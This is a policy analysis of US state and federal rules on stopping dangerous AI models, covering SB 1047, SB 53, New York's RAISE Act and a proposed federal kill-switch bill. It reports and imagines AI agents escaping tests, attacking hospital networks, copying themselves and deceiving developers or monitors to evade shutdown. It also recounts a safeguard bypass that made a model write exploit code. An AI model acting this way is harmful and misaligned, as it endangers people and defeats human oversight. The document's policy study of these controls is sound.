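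Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that, after an amendment requested by the AI company Anthropic, the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred. The final text, however, attached a similar condition to the main civil penalty for developers but not to injunctions, a distinction the section-by-section summary also makes. The attorney general could therefore have asked a court to stop an unlawful release before anyone was hurt.

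The penalty would have applied if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, the maximum would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $500 million, the maximum would have been $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one.

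Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, including stolen weights and models acting without a user's request. They would also have had to provide the full protocol and audit report on request. Employees could have told the attorney general about a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law.

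### How the drafts changed

The first versions of the bill let developers avoid the duty. Under the March draft, a developer needed a shutdown capability only until it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had hazardous capabilities, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). It could do so before training the model. The privacy committee removed a later version of this exemption, partly because developers would have been assessing a model that did not yet exist.

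| Provision | Draft of 5 June 2024 | Committee text of 18 June | As passed in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | All copies on machines held by the developer or a cluster operator, except under certain standard licences | Any of: training, the model, derivatives the developer controlled | All of: training, the model and its derivatives, if the developer controlled them |
| Training a dangerous model | Developer must "refrain" from starting | No ban | No ban |
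| Releasing a dangerous model | Developer must "refrain" from starting commercial, public or widespread use | Banned | Banned, along with most internal use |
| Court orders | Full shutdown; deletion of the model and its weights | Unchanged | Injunctions and other appropriate relief |
| State body | Frontier Model Division | Division under a five-member board | Nine-member board, no Division |

The privacy committee replaced a requirement to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model with a ban, because it thought "refrain" might only require developers to try not to release one.

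The June draft expressly allowed a court to order a full shutdown or the deletion of a model's weights, which would permanently destroy the developer's copy. But it allowed deletion and injunctions only in response to actual harm or an imminent threat. The final version removed the express reference to shutdown and deletion, and it no longer required harm for an injunction. A court could have acted earlier, but it would have had less explicit authority to order a shutdown or deletion.

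The Frontier Model Division, a new state office, would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, advised the attorney general on possible violations and issued safety guidance. Its guidance would also have covered which AI incidents were likely to justify a state of emergency and what the governor could order in response. The Division could not have ordered a shutdown itself, but the state would have had its own staff to notice when one was needed.

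The final bill dropped the Division and kept a Board of Frontier Models, which would mainly have approved regulations and guidance written by another agency. Developers would have reported to the attorney general, whose office would have needed its own technical experts to judge the reports.

### The "kill switch" and open-weight models

Critics called the shutdown capability a "kill switch" and argued that it would prevent developers from publishing their models' weights. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) objected in April that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and could be liable for uses they did not control. According to Brookings, Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li later said the provision would kill open-source AI because developers cannot control a model after they release it.

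Lawmakers changed the definition of "full shutdown" three times in response. In early June they excluded copies of a model supplied under licences that the developer neither granted at its discretion nor negotiated individually. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes this change as an answer to supporters of open-source models. CalChamber found the exception difficult to interpret.

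Later that month, the privacy committee rewrote the definition so that developers could build the capability into the hardware instead of the model. It assured the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". But its text excluded only derivatives outside the developer's control. It set no such limit on "a covered model", so critics could still argue that the duty extended to published models. The August version added that limit with the words "controlled by a developer".

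The final text addresses the objection about shutdown because it would have required a developer that had published a model's weights to be able to switch off its own copies, but not copies held by others.

The ban on release could still have kept some models from being published. The developer would have had to judge beforehand what strangers might do with the weights, and explain in its protocol how its tests assessed later modifications. Brookings reports that, in 2024, people could remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If the hospital model was safe only because it refused dangerous requests, publishing its weights might well have created an unreasonable risk. Brookings adds that existing negligence law might already require similar care.

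### The veto

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

Governor Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) described the bill's requirements only as "certain safeguards and policies" for developers and suppliers of computing power, and did not mention shutdown. He objected to regulating models by size and cost. He also argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" and that rules should be based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities develop.

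His criticism of the size threshold is somewhat relevant to the shutdown duty. The bill would not have required a shutdown capability for a small model designed to attack hospitals, which is a reason to extend the duty to more models. It would have required one for a very large model that only drafted emails. That is a reason to narrow the duty, although the burden would have been modest for a developer that ran the model on its own servers and could already cut off its users.

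Newsom may have had private doubts about the "kill switch". Fortune (2024) reports that he proposed that a group of researchers led by Li develop new safeguards. But the final bill had already addressed Li's objection about published models. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) correctly described the shutdown duty as covering models that companies "directly control".

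Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, complained that Governor Newsom had criticised it both for going too far and for not going far enough. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he said he would have welcomed the governor's comments while lawmakers could still change the text. He also warned that companies' voluntary safety commitments were unenforceable. SB 53 later made some of those commitments enforceable but left the decision to stop a model with its developer.

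## How SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave the decision to the developer

Under California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, a developer that finds its model dangerous decides for itself whether to stop it. Neither law requires a developer to stop a model or to maintain the ability to shut one down, and neither expressly lets a state official order a stop. Both laws require large frontier developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk, follow what they have published and report certain incidents.

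Suppose again that a developer with annual revenue above $500 million sells a model that can break into hospital networks and shut them down.

### What a framework must contain

SB 53 requires this developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a page in a database of AI laws. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, four of which matter most for a decision to stop:

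- how the developer sets and assesses the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- how it applies mitigations, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, based on those assessments;
- how it reviews the assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

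The developer decides what to write under each heading. It could cover the same topic by promising not to release a model that can attack hospitals until outside testers confirm that the safeguards work, or by writing that its chief executive will read the test results and then decide. SB 1047 would have required developers to describe the conditions for a full shutdown, but SB 53 does not require this.

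The framework has to cover only catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The hospital model fits the definition if it can carry out a large enough attack on its own. If a criminal directs the attack step by step, the model arguably falls outside the definition, and the developer could leave that danger out of its framework.

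The developer must publish a transparency report on each new model, with a summary of its risk assessments and their results. The report is due "before, or concurrently with" the release. A developer could therefore disclose that its model is dangerous and release it on the same day, before anyone had time to object.

The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models that it uses internally. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. The office could learn from these summaries that engineers are using a model that gets round their controls. The office must keep the summaries confidential, and the Act does not expressly let it share them with other agencies.

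### After a critical safety incident

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 the developer discovers that one of its agents broke out of a test, shut down a hospital's network and caused a patient's death. A loss of control that causes death or injury is a critical safety incident under both state laws.

If the incident still poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In California, it must also report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, by 16 March. In the report, the developer must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, but does not have to state whether it has stopped the model.

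The Office of Emergency Services must review the report. The office or the attorney general may send it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027 the office must publish anonymised figures once a year. SB 53 gives the office no power to intervene if the developer keeps the agent running. The police or another agency would need authority under another law to do so.

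New York's deadline is 72 hours, which would end on 4 March. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The developer therefore cannot delay the deadline by waiting for its investigation to finish.

Developers don't have to report many dangerous events to either office. If researchers only demonstrate that a model can shut down a hospital, the developer has nothing to report because nobody has died. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as covering only incidents with deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". The statute has one further category, under which a developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert the developer's controls, even if nobody is injured. This applies only if the deception happens outside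 a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Some of the agents that escaped from tests in 2026 might fit this category if they concealed what they were doing, but an agent that only used an unguarded internet connection would not.

SB 53 gives the state another source of information by protecting employees who work on these risks when they tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if no reportable incident has occurred. The RAISE Act has no equivalent protection. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the Act, said state labour law already covered most of the conduct in question, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

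### How the RAISE Act lost its ban on dangerous models

New York came close to adopting a duty to stop. The bill lawmakers passed in June 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical ...". The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or serious crimes by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

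Like the ban in SB 1047, this ban covered most internal use and arguably required a developer to withdraw a model found to be dangerous after release. Under its text, a court could have found a breach even if the developer had sincerely considered its model safe. MultiState describes the ban as applying when "the developer determined" that the risk was unreasonable, but the text contains no such condition.

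The June bill backed the ban with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also let the attorney general seek "injunctive or declaratory relief", so a court could have ordered a developer to take a model off the market. The bill did not require developers to be able to shut down their models.

Governor Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025. She apparently signed the June text, including the ban, according to *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (Touma, 2026). Lawmakers made the agreed changes in a second bill, which New York calls a chapter amendment. Hochul had first proposed replacing the whole text with California's wording, and lawmakers negotiated some of their own provisions back in, according to *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (Route Fifty, 2025). She objected in a memorandum that the original imposed broad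 obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

The second bill passed its final vote on 11 March 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original Act was due to take effect 90 days after its signature, so Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists it as in force from 19 March. So for eight days New York formally prohibited the deployment of unreasonably dangerous models, until the amendment replaced the text and moved the starting date to January 2027.

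| Provision | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed in June and signed in December 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on deploying a dangerous model | No | Yes, including most internal use | No |
| Duty to have a shutdown capability | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | No separate deadline | 24 hours |
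| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general and the state's emergency services division | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Injunction against the developer | Not mentioned | Available | Not mentioned |

The amendment also narrowed the incidents that developers must report. Under the original text, these included a model acting without a user's request, the escape of its weights and a critical failure of technical controls, as long as the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. An agent that broke out of a test and attacked another company would have fit that definition much more easily than the present one.

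New York's wording on what a developer's framework must contain is slightly stricter than California's, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the frameworks the two states now require as identical. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California asks only how it "approaches" them. New York's regulator could use this wording to reject a framework that merely promises careful decisions, but it still could not dictate what those decisions should be.

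### What New York's new office can do

New York's reports will go to an office called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). In September 2026, Governor Hochul announced its first full-time employee, the compliance lawyer Marc Gilman, as deputy director (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The developers DIGIT supervises pay for its work. A research centre at Binghamton University will help it review their frameworks (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*).

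DIGIT can adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act "as needed", whereas California's Office of Emergency Services can make rules only on recognizing equivalent federal reporting standards. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, lists additional reporting and publication requirements as examples of what DIGIT may consider. DIGIT could probably require developers to submit their plans for responding to an emergency, or to explain after an incident why they kept a model running.

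A rule that let DIGIT order a shutdown would be much harder to defend. Rules can only implement duties that the Act contains, and no section requires a developer to stop a dangerous model. Lawmakers deliberately removed the one provision that did. Hochul said in September that the state could investigate safeguards such as a "kill switch", but she would almost certainly need a new law to impose one.

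The RAISE Act comes closest to giving DIGIT the power to stop a model by requiring developers to register, which they do by filing a current disclosure statement. DIGIT decides the statement's form and required contents, but the Act does not let it refuse or revoke a complete statement because the model is dangerous.

The penalty for operating without a statement is also small. After a hearing, DIGIT can charge $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, which a company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in in less than seven hours. The attorney general could arguably also seek up to $1 million for failure to transmit a required document. The Paypers reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that fail to register.

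### Whether a promise to pause is binding

A developer can create its own duty to stop a model by writing one into its framework. If it promises there to withdraw any model that can attack hospitals without human help, but keeps selling such a model, both laws penalise it for failing to comply with its framework. Before SB 53, such a promise was usually only company policy.

The attorney general must be able to prove the breach, so enforcement depends on how specific the developer's promise is. It is easy to check whether a developer kept a promise to "suspend access within 24 hours if the model completes an attack in testing", but a promise to "consider pausing if risks appear unacceptable" is almost impossible to break. Because the penalty applies only to promises that a developer has made, a cautious legal department has a reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

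The developer can also rewrite the framework. If a change is material, SB 53 and the RAISE Act require the developer to publish it, with a justification, within 30 days. Neither law requires approval or a waiting period before the change takes effect.

An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety policy, made a promise of this kind, pledging to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, almost eight weeks after SB 53 did, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

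The old pledge was enforceable only if it was part of the framework that Anthropic maintained under SB 53. A developer may also keep a separate voluntary policy, which the duty to comply does not cover. If the pledge was in such a policy, Anthropic could drop it without giving the state a reason. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk would still have applied, but announcing a change of policy is not a false statement.

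If the pledge was part of the framework, Anthropic would have risked a penalty of up to $1 million by continuing development without adequate safeguards before 24 February. To remove the pledge lawfully, it only had to publish the new version of the framework and a justification by 26 March. SB 53 does not require the justification to concern safety, so a fear of falling behind competitors would have been enough.

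The new condition would also be harder to enforce than the old one. The attorney general would have to show that Anthropic had a significant lead, which depends partly on models that its competitors have not yet released.

There is a reasonable argument for letting developers revise their promises. They write them before they know what their next model can do, and a threshold may later prove badly designed. If the law made every promise permanent, developers would promise even less. But a developer is most likely to want a revision when its model is about to cross a threshold, and neither law has a separate rule for revisions made then.

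A developer might even try to change its framework, release the model the next day and publish the change a month later. The attorney general could answer that the developer must comply with the version on its website, and that leaving an outdated version up misleads the public. Delaying publication would therefore be risky, but a developer that published the change on the day of the release would face neither objection.

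Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the first such state law. According to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft, the auditor checks compliance with the framework requirements and may have no financial interest in the developer, which must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send both to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting risk management to demonstrating that it works. An auditor could reveal that a developer ignored its own promise to pause, but could not order the pause or object that the framework never promised one.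 The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

### What the attorneys general can ask for

In both states, the attorney general can seek civil penalties from a large frontier developer that fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. A smaller frontier developer must also report incidents and publish basic information about its models, but the penalty sections do not apply to it.

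Both Acts cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million. SB 1047 would have allowed a $50 million penalty against a developer that had spent $500 million on computing power for training. A state attorney general could try to count each day or each release as a separate violation, but neither law defines a violation that way. A developer that earns several million dollars a day from a model would lose far more by withdrawing it than by paying the penalty.

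Neither penalty section provides for an injunction. SB 53 allows injunctions elsewhere, but only to protect employees from retaliation for reporting a danger. A court could use that provision to stop a company from dismissing the engineer who reported the hospital model, but not to stop the model itself.

The attorneys general may be able to get an injunction under other laws. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop unlawful business practices, which can include breaches of other statutes. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets its attorney general seek a similar order against repeated or persistent illegality in business. SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave remedies under existing law intact. A developer would object that lawmakers chose a penalty as the only remedy, and in New York it could add that they removed an express reference to injunctions.

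Even if a court rejected that objection, it could normally order the developer to do only what the Act requires, such as filing a missing report or honouring a pause that its framework still promised. It could perhaps forbid an unregistered developer from operating its model in New York, but the developer could end that order by filing the statement and paying its fees. If a registered developer had promised no pause and reported everything on time, there would be no breach of either Act for a court to stop.

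California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents, according to Jefferson Public Radio. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit the same month. More staff will make it easier to find violations of the RAISE Act, but the remedies listed in the Act will still not include an order to stop a model.

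### Companies that use or host models

Davis Wright Tremaine points out that companies that only use, license or host other companies' models, or build products on them, are not frontier developers. If a hospital group runs its emergency triage on a frontier model and notices that the model is trying to get into other hospitals' systems, neither state law requires the group to stop using it or to warn anyone. A cloud company that hosts the model has no duty to cut it off, though SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to do so.

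Such companies can still use the channels that both states must provide for reports from the public. The offices must review developers' reports, but they only "may" review those from anyone else. A cloud company might be the first to notice that an agent has copied itself to a new server, and the Office of Emergency Services could lawfully decline to review its report.

Leaving these companies out spares a bank or a school that uses a frontier model from having to assess catastrophic risks it cannot test. This reason is less convincing for large cloud companies, because they can switch off machines that the developer no longer controls.

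### Disclosure or orders

Supporters of SB 53 argued that the state first needed to know what developers were doing. California's legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that incident reports enable the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". Developers test their models privately, and an official who hasn't seen the results is poorly placed to decide which model to stop. A task force that Governor Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 also emphasised transparency over penalties, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025).

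Mandatory disclosure can also protect careful companies. Without it, a developer that publishes alarming test results may lose customers to one that keeps similar results secret. Anthropic supported SB 53 because it would create a level playing field "where disclosure is mandatory, not optional", as quoted in The Independent's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* (2025).

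Hochul's objection about specificity has merit, because a ban on "unreasonable risk" gives a developer little guidance before a release. An attorney general might also enforce it only after a disaster, when the risk looks obvious. New York would have struggled to judge such cases well with the staff it had in 2026. But legislators could have met the objection by writing clearer standards, or by adding a power to order a stop only in an emergency.

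Disclosure does little good if the developer reports a danger properly and carries on. It may want to carry on because competitors could soon release similar models, and because it bears only part of the harm if a hospital shuts down. The state then knows about the danger but has no power to remove it. The reporting deadlines make the problem worse, because an agent that can copy itself or attack another target within minutes could do a lot of damage in 15 days.

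The attacks by AI agents in 2026 changed Newsom's position. In September he ordered state officials to work with outside experts on recommendations, including one on requiring an emergency shutoff. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) notes that the order did not require a shutoff. In November he released the panel's proposals, which would require developers to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency and to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The proposals would also let state officials order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system.

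*كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, describes how the power would work. The developer would have to act first, and the state could intervene only if the developer could not or would not contain a grave danger, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack. The order would remain in force during any appeal. Developers would also have to prepare containment plans with cloud companies that cover ending training runs and disabling agents, and independent experts would test the plans regularly. The panel acknowledged that models already running on outside servers would be difficult to shut down.

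This design addresses part of the case for disclosure, since the developer would still decide first and the state would not need to judge every release. But the state would need experts who could tell within hours whether a danger was real and whether the developer had contained it. A wrong order could cut hospitals off from a model they depend on, and an appeal by the developer would not suspend the order.

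The proposals are not law. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he intends to work with them to turn the proposals into legislation, according to Al Bayan.

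## How US federal authorities have stopped a model and what Congress has proposed

No federal AI law lets an American authority order a company to stop a model. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models offline using export controls, the rules that normally govern which chips and machine tools may leave the country. Six weeks later, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would give the Department of Homeland Security explicit power to order a shutdown.

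### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use for hacking and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners who defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service sells access to Anthropic's models, found and reported a way to phrase requests so that Fable 5 identified software vulnerabilities its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* reports that the government credited the finding to a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon.

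At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the letter as requiring the company, "until further notice", to apply for an individual licence before supplying either model to any other country or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The requirement included "deemed exports". Under US export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to give access to an Indian engineer in its San Francisco office, as it did for a customer in Delhi.

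In the letter, the Commerce Department also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. A person who wilfully violates the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 can go to prison for up to 20 years.

Anthropic disabled both models for every customer the same evening, although the government had not ordered it to cut off Americans. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic explained that the order took effect at once and that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An IP address shows roughly where a user is, but not whether that user is a citizen. Export law also treats permanent residents like citizens, so even a passport check would have misclassified some people.

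A complete shutdown of Fable 5 was therefore almost unavoidable, and the government could have foreseen it. Anthropic probably had more choice over Mythos 5, because it knew the few organisations that used it. Some of them could perhaps have confirmed within days which of their staff were American.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but did not mention exemptions for Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had assessed "diversion risks", the risk that the model would reach unintended users, and listed the approved organisations in an annex. Mythos 5, the version with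 fewer safeguards, therefore came back before Fable 5, presumably because officials could name its users.

On 30 June the department withdrew the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 from the next day. The company had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests.

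### What the order lacked

Nobody outside the government could have predicted the order from published rules. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The Commerce Department may privately tell a company that an activity requires a licence, and Just Security notes that it has often done this for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But it had not published a test for how dangerous an AI model's abilities must be, or how easily users must be able to bypass its safeguards, before the department would act.

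In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic argued that the standard the government seemed to be using would stop nearly all new releases, because every developer's safeguards have some narrow weakness. It later gave the task in Amazon's report to eight other models, and all of them, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. Outsiders could not check them against the government's evidence, because the government did not publish it.

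According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, and officials had described the evidence only verbally. The public learned what the letter demanded when Bloomberg reported on it four days later. Just Security had to infer the legal basis from press reports. By contrast, when the European Commission restricts a general-purpose model, it must state its reasons and explain how to appeal.

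Anthropic also had no workable procedure for getting the models back. It could apply for licences, but individual licences make little sense for a product that it says had reached hundreds of millions of people. The letter set no review date and did not specify which improvements would be enough. The two sides negotiated instead, and by the end of the month Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside official testers and significant computing power for government research. These commitments may be sensible, but Anthropic negotiated them while its best products were offline.

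Anthropic would have had difficulty challenging the controls in court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review of federal agencies, although a company can still argue that a decision is unconstitutional or exceeds the department's powers. Anthropic might have had a good argument that the controls exceeded those powers, because a customer who uses a model over the internet never receives its weights, so it is unclear what the company exports. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that the letter targeted the models themselves, and that the department had previously said that potential access to technology does not by itself count as releasing it. Anthropic complied and the controls ended within three weeks, so the question remains open.

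On 18 June, several members of Congress wrote to Lutnick that the order appeared to be a significant new use of export controls and raised questions for the whole industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

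The order had the advantage of working within hours. If the bypass had been as serious as officials feared, a month of hearings would have left a powerful hacking tool available to any paying customer. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it did so under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI, without issuing an order, to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of approved partners, and OpenAI delayed the full public launch. The company could legally have refused, but it may have felt pressure to comply after what had happened to Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he did not mind extensive safety testing, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", as quoted by CNA.

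### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 9917, on 23 July. The bill includes a duty to be able to stop a model, similar to the one in SB 1047, and a power to order a stop, which SB 1047 did not give to any agency.

The bill would cover a company that meets three conditions. It must operate an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, or a product that contains such a system. It must offer the system to others over the internet or in a similar way. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which are state laws, count a developer's entire revenue instead. A large retailer that has just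 started to sell access to its own frontier model might therefore qualify only under the state laws, while a new developer with one successful model could qualify under all three texts.

The company need not have developed the system. A cloud company that earns $500 million by hosting another company's model would apparently qualify, although the state laws leave it out. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of the bill's enactment and then every year, so these thresholds might soon change. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* reports that CISA would also determine which incidents count, but the bill's text gives it no power to change how incidents are defined.

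Within the same 90 days, the department would have to adopt rules requiring covered companies to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop running the system;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use that the company or the department has identified as risky;
- shut the system down.

The list omits training, which SB 1047's full shutdown included. The federal bill also does not limit the duty to copies that the company controls. A developer that sold access to a model and published its weights could therefore worry, as SB 1047's early critics did, about having to shut down copies on other people's computers. When updating the definitions, the department would have to consider how companies distribute weights, so it could solve this problem by rule.

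When writing the rules, the department would have to consider a graduated approach, in which a company might first slow a system down, disable one of its abilities or move customers to an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. A hospital that relies on a model to prioritise patients would be much better off using an earlier version than losing the model entirely.

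### How an order would work

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident "has occurred". The order could include any of the four steps above but would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The Secretary could also decide to do nothing.

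The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and records, and warn users as far as practicable. The department would then have to verify compliance, for example by inspection, and report to Congress on the order and the finding behind it.

Suppose the Secretary ordered a shutdown at noon on Monday 1 March 2027. The company could ask for reconsideration until noon on Wednesday, but the request would not suspend the order. If it filed at the last moment, the Secretary would have until 8 March to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., until 30 April. The court could probably suspend the order under its general powers, although the bill does not mention this.

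These steps give a company more protection than Anthropic had in June, because the order must meet a stated condition, reconsideration has a deadline and a court can review the order. But the bill does not specify how an order ends. A company that had repaired its model by May would have no right to a new decision and might have to negotiate, much as Anthropic did. The bill also does not expressly require the Secretary to give the company written reasons, although the court would need some explanation to review.

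A company that failed to maintain the required abilities or to report an incident would face a penalty of up to $2 million a day. Breaching the emergency provisions, including an order, would carry a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The department would first have to give notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The higher penalty would soon ruin a company that takes in $500 million a year from its models, or about $1.4 million a day. A company that takes in $30 billion a year, or about $82 million a day, could in principle pay and carry on. The department could then ask the attorney general to sue, and a judge's order would be harder to ignore. Trivial breaches and technical defects would not count if the company corrected them within 30 days of discovering them.

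### Whether the department must wait for harm

The bill defines four kinds of covered incident:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
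- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Because one of these must already have occurred, the department could not act on a prediction. If researchers showed that a model on sale could shut down hospitals, the Secretary could not order the developer to withdraw it on that evidence alone. The bill mentions credible risk only in connection with the graduated approach that the department must consider in its rules. Those rules could require companies to be able to slow a risky system down, but probably could not require them to actually slow it. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, nonetheless praised the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

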